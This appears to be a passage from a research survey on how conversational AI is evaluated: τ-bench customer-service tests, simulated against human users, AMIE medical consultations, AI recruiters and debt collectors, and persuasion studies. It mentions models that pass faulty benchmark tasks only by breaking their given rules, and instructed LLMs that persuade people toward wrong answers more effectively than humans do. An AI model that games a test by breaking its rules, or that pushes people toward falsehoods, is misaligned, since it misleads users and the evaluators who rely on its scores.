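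*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes a similar failure in 20 Questions. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, asked fairly good questions but often guessed the wrong object. In some games, it did so because it had lost track of what the answers ruled out.

### What being asked does to people

Until recently, most researchers judged clarifying questions by the answers they led to and by whether users liked them. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined what people do with the answer afterwards. In its November 2026 experiment, 180 people each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. The researchers prepared all the answers in advance, each three paragraphs long, and two of the three that each person received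 contained a mistake that broke a stated requirement. For example, the instructions might say that the lock had to be working within a week. If the participant said they would rather install it themselves, the assistant might recommend a lock that fit this preference but would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
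| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and spent less time checking the response. This is partly a real benefit, because the responses they received reflected preferences they had just expressed, whereas the other group's responses assumed preferences at random. It makes sense that they asked for fewer changes to suit their taste. They had also already thought about some of the options, which could have made the response quicker to read.

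But they also accepted more faulty answers. Acceptance rose by 15 points for correct answers and 13 for faulty ones, so the questions seem to have made people more willing to accept answers in general, without much change in how well they told good ones from bad. They recalled noticing 40% of the mistakes, compared with 50% in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance.

The extra acceptance occurred mostly when the mistake was in a part that the assistant had asked about. In those cases, as with the late lock, people accepted the answer 60% of the time. They accepted it 43% of the time when the mistake was in the part that no question had covered, close to the 39% for people who had answered no questions. Participants may have felt that a topic was settled once they had discussed it, or they may have looked less closely at a paragraph that matched their wishes. The experiment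 can't separate these explanations because anyone who answered a question also got a paragraph that fitted the answer.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that after an assistant asks about part of an answer, it should run extra checks on that part. For example, after asking who will install the lock, the assistant would compare the delivery date with the one-week deadline before recommending the lock.

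## Customer-service tests and simulated users

A customer-service agent handling a return has to find out which order the customer means, apply the shop's rules and change the right record in its database. The best-known test of this kind of work is *τ-bench*. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released it in June 2024. Tau stands for tool, agent and user. The original test has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline, with a simulated user as the customer.

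### Returning an air purifier

In one shop task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. The customer's part comes with written instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a policy manual and a set of tools for reading and changing the shop's records. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, reproduce a run with GPT-4o as the customer, which went roughly like this:

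1. The customer says that the air purifier isn't working well.
2. The agent has to establish who the customer is, so it asks for a name and ZIP code, plus the order number if the customer has it.
3. The customer gives the name and ZIP code but doesn't remember the order number. The agent looks up the account and finds the order.
4. The customer confirms that only the air purifier is going back and that the refund should go to PayPal.
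5. The agent calls the tool that records the return.

Software then compares the shop's database with the one correct final state, which the test's designers worked out in advance. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the task required the agent to give. The agent succeeds only if it passes both checks. Even a courteous agent fails if it returns the whole order or promises a refund without recording one.

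### Tasks in which the customer has to act

Some customer-service problems require the customer to act as well as talk. If a customer's phone has no mobile data, a support agent can switch on roaming in the company's system, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the agent and the customer control different things. The simulated customer has a simulated phone with 30 functions, such as checking the status bar or switching airplane mode on and off. Software combined small faults into bigger problems and confirmed that each one had a solution, producing 2,285 tasks, of which the standard test uses 114. The agent succeeds if the phone works at the end.

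GPT-4.1 solved 74% of the retail tasks, 56% of the airline tasks and 34% of the telecom tasks. To find out how much of the telecom difficulty came from working through a customer, the researchers replaced the conversation with a written ticket and gave the agent control of the customer's phone. This raised GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 percentage points and that of the reasoning model o4-mini by 25. Some of this gain may have come from the ticket, which stated exactly what counted as success. Long problems were hard in both setups, and with a customer involved, both models failed nearly every task that needed more than seven actions.

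Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, from March 2026, adds a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. A task draws on 18.6 of them on average, according to Sierra. To handle a disputed payment, the agent might have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in the correct order. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort did best, solving about 25% of the tasks. Performance rose only to 40% when the researchers supplied exactly the documents needed, so most failures had some cause other than the search.

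The same release includes spoken conversations. Sierra's *τ-voice* reuses 278 of the text tasks with the same tools and final check, so its scores can be compared directly with the text scores.

| Agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Text, with reasoning | about 85% |
| Text, without reasoning | about 54% |
| Voice, clean audio | 31% to 51% |
| Voice, with noise, accents and interruptions | 26% to 38% |

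Many voice failures began with a misheard name or email address, because the agent can't do anything else until it confirms who is calling. By May 2026, Barres reported that voice agents had closed most of the gap with text models that don't reason.

### Succeeding every time

A company's agent handles the same kind of return again and again, so an occasional success isn't enough. τ-bench therefore introduced *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If a tester runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed, the estimate for that task is

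C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With three successes in four runs, there are six possible pairs of runs, and three of those pairs contain only successes. The estimate of pass^2 is therefore 3/6 = 0.5. Simply squaring 3/4 would give 0.56, which is too high on average because it allows a run to pair with itself.

If an agent has a 90% chance of success at every task and its attempts are independent, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. This is the lowest value possible with a 90% average. Real collections mix easy and hard tasks, which raises the figure. If the agent always solves half the tasks and solves the other half 80% of the time, its average is still 90%, but pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2, or 58%. If it always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, pass^8 is 90%.

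The figures that accompany *τ-bench* show how far real results can be from the equal-difficulty case. On the airline tasks in 2024, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of 42%, a pass^2 of 27.3%, a pass^3 of 22% and a pass^4 of 20%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^4 would have been 0.42⁴, or 3%. Assuming that each task ran four times, only one breakdown of the 50 tasks fits all four figures:

| Successes in four runs | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
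|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 10 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 14 |

So about half the tasks sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and a customer with one of those requests would have depended on luck.

### Faults in the airline tasks

Some of the 14 tasks that GPT-4o never solved may have been faulty. Researchers at Princeton University state in *τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have problems in their grading or specification. Their *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps the other 26 tasks, describes the faults. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details. Others require the agent to cancel a flight against the policy manual, so an agent that obeys the manual fails. Some requests are ambiguous, and others are impossible because they concern past dates.

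The highest accuracy was 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 sound ones. The agent that scored 83.1% got at most 58.8% on the full set, so it must have failed at least about two-thirds of the faulty tasks. Old airline scores therefore understate what agents could do, by more than 20 points for the best agents.

High scores on the original tasks are also hard to interpret. An agent that passed every sound task and no others would score 52%. LLM Stats' *TAU-bench Airline*, which collects developers' own results, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 first with 70%, or 35 successes, at least nine of them on faulty tasks. A model can pass an ambiguous task by happening to read it as the designers did, but it can pass some of the other faulty tasks only by breaking the rules it was given.

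Small differences between models' scores on these tests mean very little. In *TAU-bench Airline*, an earlier Princeton leaderboard, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lead with 56%, while the best result for the newer GPT-5 is 48%. That eight-point gap is only four tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce in a single run. Princeton also withdrew the results of one agent design because its built-in examples included tasks from the test.

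Some of the same researchers measured consistency on its own in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if every run has the same result, 0.36 if four runs in five succeed, and 0 if half do. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, though its pass^k is zero. On the 26 sound tasks, the most accurate agent scored 0.77 for consistency, and another, less than five points behind in accuracy, scored 0.50. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that reliability, which in their definition also covers robustness and well-judged confidence, had improved much less than accuracy.

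### Telecom is nearly solved and banking isn't

Sierra's March 2026 release corrected airline, retail and telecom tasks. Many of the corrections came from an audit by Amazon, and some came from Anthropic. Scores from before and after the corrections don't measure quite the same thing, and the domains differ so much that averaging their scores would hide most of what matters. The newest results include those for Kolibri-1, a model from the German developer Aleph Alpha. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* gives the model's scores from October 2026, at high reasoning effort.

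| Model | Retail (τ²) | Airline (τ²) | Telecom (τ²) | Banking (τ³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, June 2025 | 74% | 56% | 34% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2, high effort, March 2026 | – | – | – | about 25% |
| Kolibri-1, high effort, October 2026 | 69.9% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 38.1% |

Kolibri-1 isn't among the strongest models of late 2026, so the leading ones may well do better at banking. Telecom went from the hardest domain to the easiest in little more than a year. One likely reason is that its tasks combine a limited set of faults, and software can generate thousands more such tasks for practice.

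It is odd that a model this good at telecom scores below GPT-4.1 on retail. Different set-ups could explain the gap, and so could mistakes by the simulated customers, which also count against the agent. Barres and colleagues had people check conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both customer and agent. The customer made errors in 40% of the retail conversations, 47% of the airline ones and 16% of the telecom ones. In 12%, 13% and 6% of the conversations respectively, the error made the task impossible. The telecom customer makes fewer errors partly because the software supplies the phone's status, so the customer doesn't have to make it up.

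### People in the customer's place

Two studies from 2026 had people play the customer and left the agent, the tasks and the database check unchanged. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. Zhou and colleagues used all 165 tasks.

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
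| Customers | People in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria | 451 people in the US |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US only) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated users | 50%, by choice of tasks | up to 77.8% |

In a study by Zhou and colleagues, a person playing a customer named Daiki Johnson answered a request for a name and ZIP code with "Daiki Johnson 80273", wasn't sure which order it was, and needed eight messages. GPT-4o had needed three when playing the same customer. Short replies like this were more common from people, who wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Words such as "please" and "thanks" appeared in 15% of people's messages and 49% of GPT-4o's. In a study by Seshadri and colleagues, where GPT-4o also played the customer, such words appeared in 20% of people's messages and 39% of GPT-4o's, and the simulated users asked questions about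 twice as often as people did.

Simulated users also tend to give more information at the start, so the agent avoids much of the trouble that models have when requirements arrive piece by piece. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5-mini, as the simulated user, used 43% of its words in its first two messages, compared with 32% for people.

Differences in patience are harder to measure. When an agent opened the wrong booking, a human customer wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, simulating a customer, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong booking. But openly emotional language was rare, appearing in 1.3% of people's messages and 1.3% of GPT-5-mini's on the same 50 tasks. The human participants were also paid to play customers, and someone whose own holiday is at stake may lose patience sooner.

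The agent did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer than with people in that role. Some of this gap comes from the role-play, so it may overstate how much worse agents do with real customers than the published scores suggest. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human participants and 45 with simulated customers. They traced 62% of the failures to the customer in the first group and 40% in the second. Real customers are vague and make mistakes too, but they already know what they want to return, while a participant can fail the task by overlooking a line of the instructions and returning the wrong lamp.

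Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation overstates the difficulty of the hardest tasks and understates that of moderate ones. On tasks where all five simulated runs had failed, 30.8% of attempts with Americans succeeded. Fresh runs with the same simulated user would probably have produced some successes too, because an agent that can solve a task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times running. The finding about moderate tasks is more convincing. Where three of the five simulated runs had succeeded, only 39% of attempts with people did, although this level too contains just three tasks.

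A single simulated score can also hide differences between groups of customers. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55 in these two groups, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the lower rate is based on only 22 participants. Success rates for young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

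An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer, so a developer could raise the score without changing the agent. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Neither study had people talk to several different agents, so it is unknown whether simulated users rank agents correctly, which is what most leaderboard readers want to know. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulated users, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

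### Making simulated users more like people

Zhou and colleagues combined their measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into a realism index from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people. The best of the 31 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. A model's general ability predicted its realism poorly. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, slightly higher than GPT-5.1 at 73.5.

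Four of the 31 models were trained specifically to imitate users or to sound more human, and they scored between 46.9 and 67.2. One of them, UserLM-8B, put nearly twice as many names, codes and numbers into each message as people did, and sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. Comparing these small models with GPT-5.1 is a little unfair. But HumanLike-7B scored 59.8, while Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary model it appears to be based on, scored 69.5, so this kind of training seems to have made the results worse.

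Agents succeeded less often with these four simulated users than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions. A simulated user that loses track of its goal is difficult in a different way from an impatient customer, so a lower success rate does not necessarily mean the simulation is realistic.

Prompting simulated users to act more like people had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show annoyance after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. Its overall index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction to limit politeness, which brought simulated results closer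 to human ones for some of the groups that simulation had represented worst.

### Judging whether the customer was well served

Models often grade conversations as well as taking part in them. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants filled in a survey about the agent after each conversation, and GPT-5.1 answered the same questions. Its ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale on whether the agent seemed human and by 18% on overall performance, but slightly lower on whether the agent had completed the task. Developers who rely on such ratings could easily conclude that customers enjoy talking to an agent that they find robotic.

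The database check's results also differ from customers' judgments. People rated 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures as successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes as unsuccessful or only partly successful. This 33% probably includes many correct refusals, since the check usually passed an agent that had turned down a request because of the shop's policy. Among the 70.6%, some tasks had faulty answer keys, but customers can also be wrong. They can't see the database, so they may leave satisfied without knowing that a refund went to the wrong card.

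The human results also depend on a model judge. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen the conversations and kept only those in which it judged that the participant had played the part properly. GPT-5 agreed with one of the researchers on 43 of the 51 conversations they both assessed. The researcher would have kept nearly all the conversations GPT-5 accepted, but GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that the researcher would have kept. If those six were clumsier than the rest, the participants in the final results were slightly easier to serve than real people are.

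## Comparisons with people doing the same conversational job

In the customer-service tests, people played only the customer, so the scores don't show how a trained employee would have done on the same tasks. Lin and colleagues' early planning study put people in the assistant's role, but it used invented puzzles. In the experiments below, patients, job applicants or borrowers talk either to an AI system or to a person who does the job for a living, and the researchers compare the results.

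### Physicians and AMIE

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a system Google built on language models to question patients and suggest diagnoses. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 20 primary care physicians on 159 cases. Trained actors played the patient in each case, talking by text chat with AMIE and with one of the physicians without knowing which was which. Specialists who assessed the conversations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 criteria, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

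The physicians weren't used to consulting by text chat, which probably held them back. When the researchers had AMIE diagnose the patients from the physicians' conversations, it did about as well as it had with its own, and better than the physicians had. So AMIE and the physicians had gathered equally useful information, mostly within the first ten turns, and AMIE's advantage was in interpreting it.

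The newest comparison, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tests AMIE on video calls. A system that reasons for 20 seconds before each reply can't hold a spoken conversation, so this version divides the work among three agents running on Gemini 3 models. One talks to the patient and replies after 2.6 seconds on average. Another updates the possible diagnoses and the list of things to ask, at most once every ten seconds. The third checks the video and audio for signs such as a cough and records them. Ten physicians and AMIE each handled the same 100 acted cases, and other physicians marked the consultations against a checklist written for each case.

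| | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis listed first | 91% | 77% |
| Right diagnosis among the first three | 98% | 90% |
| History-taking | 86% | 78% |
| Observation and examination | 74% | 47% |
| Treatment planning | 79% | 67% |
| Whole checklist | 83% | 68% |

The difference in the second row could be due to chance. The largest gap by far is in examination, because the physicians tended to ask about symptoms while AMIE asked patients to move a joint or press on their abdomen. Nagda and colleagues suggest that the physicians were following habits from in-person practice, where they would do the examination themselves. It is unclear whether all the extra manoeuvres are worth a patient's time, so AMIE's 15-point lead on the whole checklist partly reflects which actions earn points. AMIE also had an advantage after the call, when it could combine several drafts of its diagnosis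 and plan.

The physicians had to keep their cameras off because AMIE has no face, and this may have reduced their rapport with the actors. The actors still tended to favour the physicians on building rapport and partnership, but the difference was not statistically significant. AMIE also missed things that a person would probably have noticed. In one consultation, the patient showed their left knee when the problem was in the right one, and AMIE carried on.

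Actors who play patients know their case and answer what they are asked. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) instead tested an earlier, text-based version of AMIE with 100 real patients who had booked urgent appointments at a clinic in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the appointment while a physician watched, ready to step in, but no conversation had to be stopped. Among the 98 patients who then saw their clinician, the eventual diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases and among its first seven in 90%.

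Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly as the clinicians' overall, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had more information, since they could examine the patient and received AMIE's transcript before the appointment, though in 27% of survey responses they hadn't had a chance to read it. The study had no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE, so it can't show whether talking to AMIE improved care. In an earlier study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, AMIE did about as well as clinicians in cases that ran over three visits, but the patients were actors.

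### When the user has to lead

AMIE decides what to ask, whereas people using an ordinary chatbot have to decide what to tell it, and the results are much worse. Andrew Bean and others gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and what they should do. Some used one of three models from 2024, including GPT-4o, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the models alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did no worse than the people with chatbots. Its members were laypeople, so the study doesn't show how chatbots compare with physicians.

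Suppose a man has a severe headache that came on within seconds, which can mean bleeding around the brain. He types that he has a terrible headache and that light hurts his eyes, but he doesn't mention how suddenly it started because he doesn't know that this matters. The model's reply includes no question about the onset. It lists migraine, tension headache and, further down, a bleed. He has heard of migraines, so he takes a painkiller and goes to bed. A model given the full scenario would have recommended calling an ambulance.

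Some invented figures show how quickly such losses add up. Suppose the decisive facts reach the model in 70% of conversations, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and the user picks it out of the reply half the time:

0.7 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 33%

Testing the model alone measures only the 95%. Raising that to 100% would bring the result to just 35%, while getting the decisive facts every time would bring it to 47.5%. The model would have to ask for many of those facts, but ordinary chat models often answer an unclear request without asking any questions.

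*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* calls the first of these losses the *preformulation gap*, the distance between a vague, played-down or misdirected complaint and a problem that a clinician can work on. Physicians close it by taking a history. In an older outpatient study that the paper cites, the referral letter and history together pointed to the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. The same gap appeared at the Boston clinic, where two volunteers had to leave the study because they really wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their chart, a pregnancy in one case and a mental health problem in the other.

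AMIE is designed to deal with much of this. It questions the patient until it can tell the likely diagnoses apart, then summarises what it has understood and invites corrections before giving an opinion. This plausibly explains its better results, but the studies can't confirm it because they also used different models, cases and people playing the patient.

### Seventy thousand job applications

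A job interviewer also depends on information that the other person has. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment at a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the experiment randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human recruiter, a voice agent called Anna AI, or a choice between the two. Anna said at the start that it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Human recruiters made every hiring decision from the interview and a standardised test, so the experiment changed only who asked the questions.

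Applicants assigned to Anna received a job offer in 9.73% of cases, compared with 8.70% for those assigned to a person, a relative increase of 12%, or about one extra offer per hundred applications. Anna's applicants were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be in it after a month. Of the company's recruiters who were surveyed, only 15% had expected the AI to lead to more offers, and 61% had expected its interviews to be worse.

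Recruiters may have made more offers after Anna's interviews partly because they applied lower standards. They had conducted their own interviews but only read Anna's, and someone who has just sat through an awkward conversation may well judge it more harshly than someone who reads it afterwards. Later outcomes suggest that lower standards don't explain the whole increase. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by Anna were 6% more likely to be employed a month later. In a later version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that the people hired were no less productive.

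Anna's advantage seems to come from consistency. It varied less in how it followed the guide than the 131 recruiters in the experiment did, while still responding to what applicants said. The difference was modest on at least one measure, with 42% of Anna's interviews covering enough topics and opening and closing naturally, compared with 39% of the recruiters'. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical trouble affected 7%. The overall results include these cases.

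When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI. This probably overstates their enthusiasm a little, because Anna phoned those who hadn't decided and asked them to choose. Applicants who chose the AI had lower average test scores than those who chose a person. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian thinks current voice agents are best suited to high-volume, structured hiring, which fits these 10-to-20-minute interviews. He became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment company after the study ended.

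### Promises to a debt collector

Collecting debts by phone is closer to negotiation than interviewing applicants is. Applicants want the interview to go well, whereas borrowers who have missed a payment mostly want the call to end, and the caller wants them to promise to pay. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both AI and human callers. For a random sample of overdue debts, AI called half the borrowers through the fifth day, and people called the other half. From the sixth day, people called everyone.

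On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to an AI caller than to a human, and 18 points less likely to pay that day. By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected a share of the overdue balances that was 12 points smaller. Human callers then took over and closed most of the gap, but 0.8 points remained on day 30, and that barely shrank over the next 11 months. Borrowers whom an AI had called first were also slightly more likely to miss later payments.

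The data include 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so these AI callers were far less capable than Anna. Their conversations were 31 seconds shorter on average, and a current model could surely keep a borrower talking for longer. Choi and colleagues also found that borrowers were less likely to keep a promise made to an AI. They suggest that breaking one's word to a machine feels less wrong than breaking it to a person. If so, better conversation would close only part of the gap, but this experiment cannot show how much would remain today.

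### Persuaders with money at stake

People who try to persuade strangers in experiments often have little reason to make an effort. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid their human persuaders for success. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-option questions, which they answered while chatting with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the chat partner had secret instructions to argue for either the right or the wrong answer.

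| Partner was arguing for | Quiz takers who followed Claude | Quiz takers who followed a person |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Either | 67.5% | 59.9% |

The first row has less room for a difference, because many quiz takers would have chosen the right answer anyway. The second row is more worrying. Analysis of the messages suggests that Claude expressed more conviction than the human persuaders did. Its influence faded during the quiz, while theirs did not, perhaps because people noticed that such a confident partner was often wrong.

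Those human persuaders were motivated, but they were ordinary online workers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with an unrelated chat, and how many points further AI moved it. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several older models.

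| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a 1,154-person tournament | The tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | Choice of issues, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

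The last three groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let the debaters reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. They then made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could have been due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average effect.

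The AI's main advantage was the volume of text it produced. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The lead could well be smaller in a spoken debate, because people speak several times faster than these debaters typed and an AI would need time to say 300 words aloud.

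In a final experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers from a fundraising firm did. So the failure of the Chinese debt callers doesn't mean that people generally refuse to part with money when the request comes from a machine. But a donation during a chat is small and voluntary, while repaying a debt may mean going without something else.

### Different jobs and different opponents

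Results from one conversational job don't transfer easily to another. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that even within persuasion, studies disagree about whether models are more persuasive than people, and that context explains much of the disagreement. The jobs in this section differ from one another more than those persuasion studies do.

| Job | Who has the information | What counts as success | The human comparison |
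|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing acted patients | The patient, who has a script | Known diagnosis, checklist, ratings | Physicians, typing or with cameras off |
| Working out what to do when ill | The user has the symptoms, the model the medical knowledge | Right condition and next step | Laypeople with their usual sources |
| Interviewing for a job | The applicant | Offers, starts, staying a month | Recruiters doing their normal work |
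| Collecting a debt | Both know the debt, only the borrower knows what they can afford | Money repaid | Professional callers paid by results |
| Steering quiz answers | The persuader knows the right answer | The answer chosen | Online workers paid for success |
| Changing policy views | Both can know the facts, but the AI recalls more of them quickly | Change in stated agreement | From amateurs to champion debaters |

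Typing suits language models, and the physicians in the first AMIE study, the debaters and the canvassers all had to type. The recruiters and debt collectors worked by voice, as they do every day, so those two studies are the fairest tests of people at their normal level. A 2025 voice agent did slightly better than the recruiters, while a much older one did far worse than the debt collectors. The outcomes in these two studies, such as whether a new employee turned up for work, are also the hardest to dispute, since a checklist can reward the wrong habits and a change of opinion may quickly fade.

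AI does best in these comparisons when the other person is willing to answer and the job benefits from asking every question every time. A recruiter on the tenth interview of the day may skip a topic, and a physician may skip an examination. In persuasion, AI outperforms people for a different reason, since it needs little information from the other person and can produce a great deal itself. Moore and colleagues' experiments with o3 also suggested that these are different abilities.

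### Sounding human

A Turing test measures whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. In one that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran in 2025, each judge chatted by text with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the actual person 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a particular persona, and 36% of the time when it wasn't.

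A paragraph of instructions can thus determine whether the same model passes or fails, but it doesn't make the model any better at diagnosis or planning. In the tangram games, similar instructions led most partners to take GPT-5 for a person but hardly improved how well the pairs understood each other. A model can also do the job well while seeming less natural than a person. Applicants found conversations with Anna clearly less natural than those with recruiters, but they rated the quality of the interviews about the same, and more of those Anna interviewed got jobs. Actors who consulted AMIE by video preferred the physicians' conversational rhythm, though AMIE made better diagnoses.

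People's beliefs about their partner can still affect the outcome. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Xueming Luo and others in which AI callers offered borrowers an attractive loan renewal. The AI callers sold as well as proficient human callers, but their success rate fell by 80% when they began by disclosing that they were machines, even though they were just as fluent. Anna made the same disclosure to job applicants, and only about one in twenty refused to continue.

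### How people change when the partner is an AI

Chicago Booth reports that applicants also spoke more directly to Anna, and used fewer filler words, than applicants did with a human recruiter. Jabarian and Henkel's transcripts show that applicants asked Anna fewer questions and did less *backchannelling*, which is saying "mm-hm" or "right" to show that you are following. In interviews with human recruiters, applicants who did more of either were less likely to get an offer, so the decrease looks like an improvement for the employer. But applicants who ask fewer questions may also learn less about the job, such as its night shifts.

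In open-ended work, the question is who comes up with the ideas. Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate*, had pairs write stories in alternating turns of about 27 words. There were 36 stories by two people, 97 by a person and a model, and 80 by two copies of a model. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. To measure each turn's contribution, the researchers used another model, Gemma 4 31B, to calculate how surprising its words were, in bits per token:

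novelty = surprise given the story so far − surprise with no context

transience = surprise of the next turn given the story and this turn − surprise of the next turn given only the story before it

resonance = novelty − transience

If one writer brings in a dragon, the turn's surprise might be 5.0 bits with no context and 4.6 bits given the story so far. The drop is small because nothing led up to a dragon, and the novelty is −0.4. If the partner then writes about the dragon, the dragon turn might lower the surprise of that reply from 4.5 to 3.8 bits, a transience of −0.7. The resonance is −0.4 + 0.7 = 0.3. A turn that describes a castle already in the story might have a novelty of −1.5 and a transience of −0.2, for a resonance of −1.3. High resonance therefore means that a turn was unexpected and that the partner took it up.

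In mixed pairs, the people tended to write the dragon turns and the models the castle turns. The partners also differed more in emotional tone than partners in human-only or model-only pairs. Fundal and colleagues conclude that writing with an AI is a distinct kind of collaboration, not a halfway point between those two. That may be right, but the imbalance alone is weak evidence for it. If people always wrote one way and models always wrote another, a mixed pair would be unbalanced even if neither partner adapted to the other. A stronger test would check whether the same person introduces more when writing with a model than with another person, but this study used different people in the two conditions.

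Ordinary use shows a similar division of labour. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, used language models to trace who had introduced each goal and requirement in 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. In these conversations, people did 75% to 89% of the work of shaping goals, and the models did nearly all the work of carrying them out. But the models also introduced about a third of the specific requirements in academic writing and nearly half of those in data analysis.

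Assistants also influenced requirements that users stated themselves. In a small sample of these, 60% arose after the assistant had produced something, such as a draft, that made the user realise what was missing or wrong, much as proposals did in Lin and colleagues' planning task. Users don't seem to keep track of this influence. When ten people saw an analysis of their own conversations, their estimates of who had contributed what changed by nearly two points on a five-point scale. Without matching conversations between two people, we can't tell whether users would have kept better track with a human colleague.

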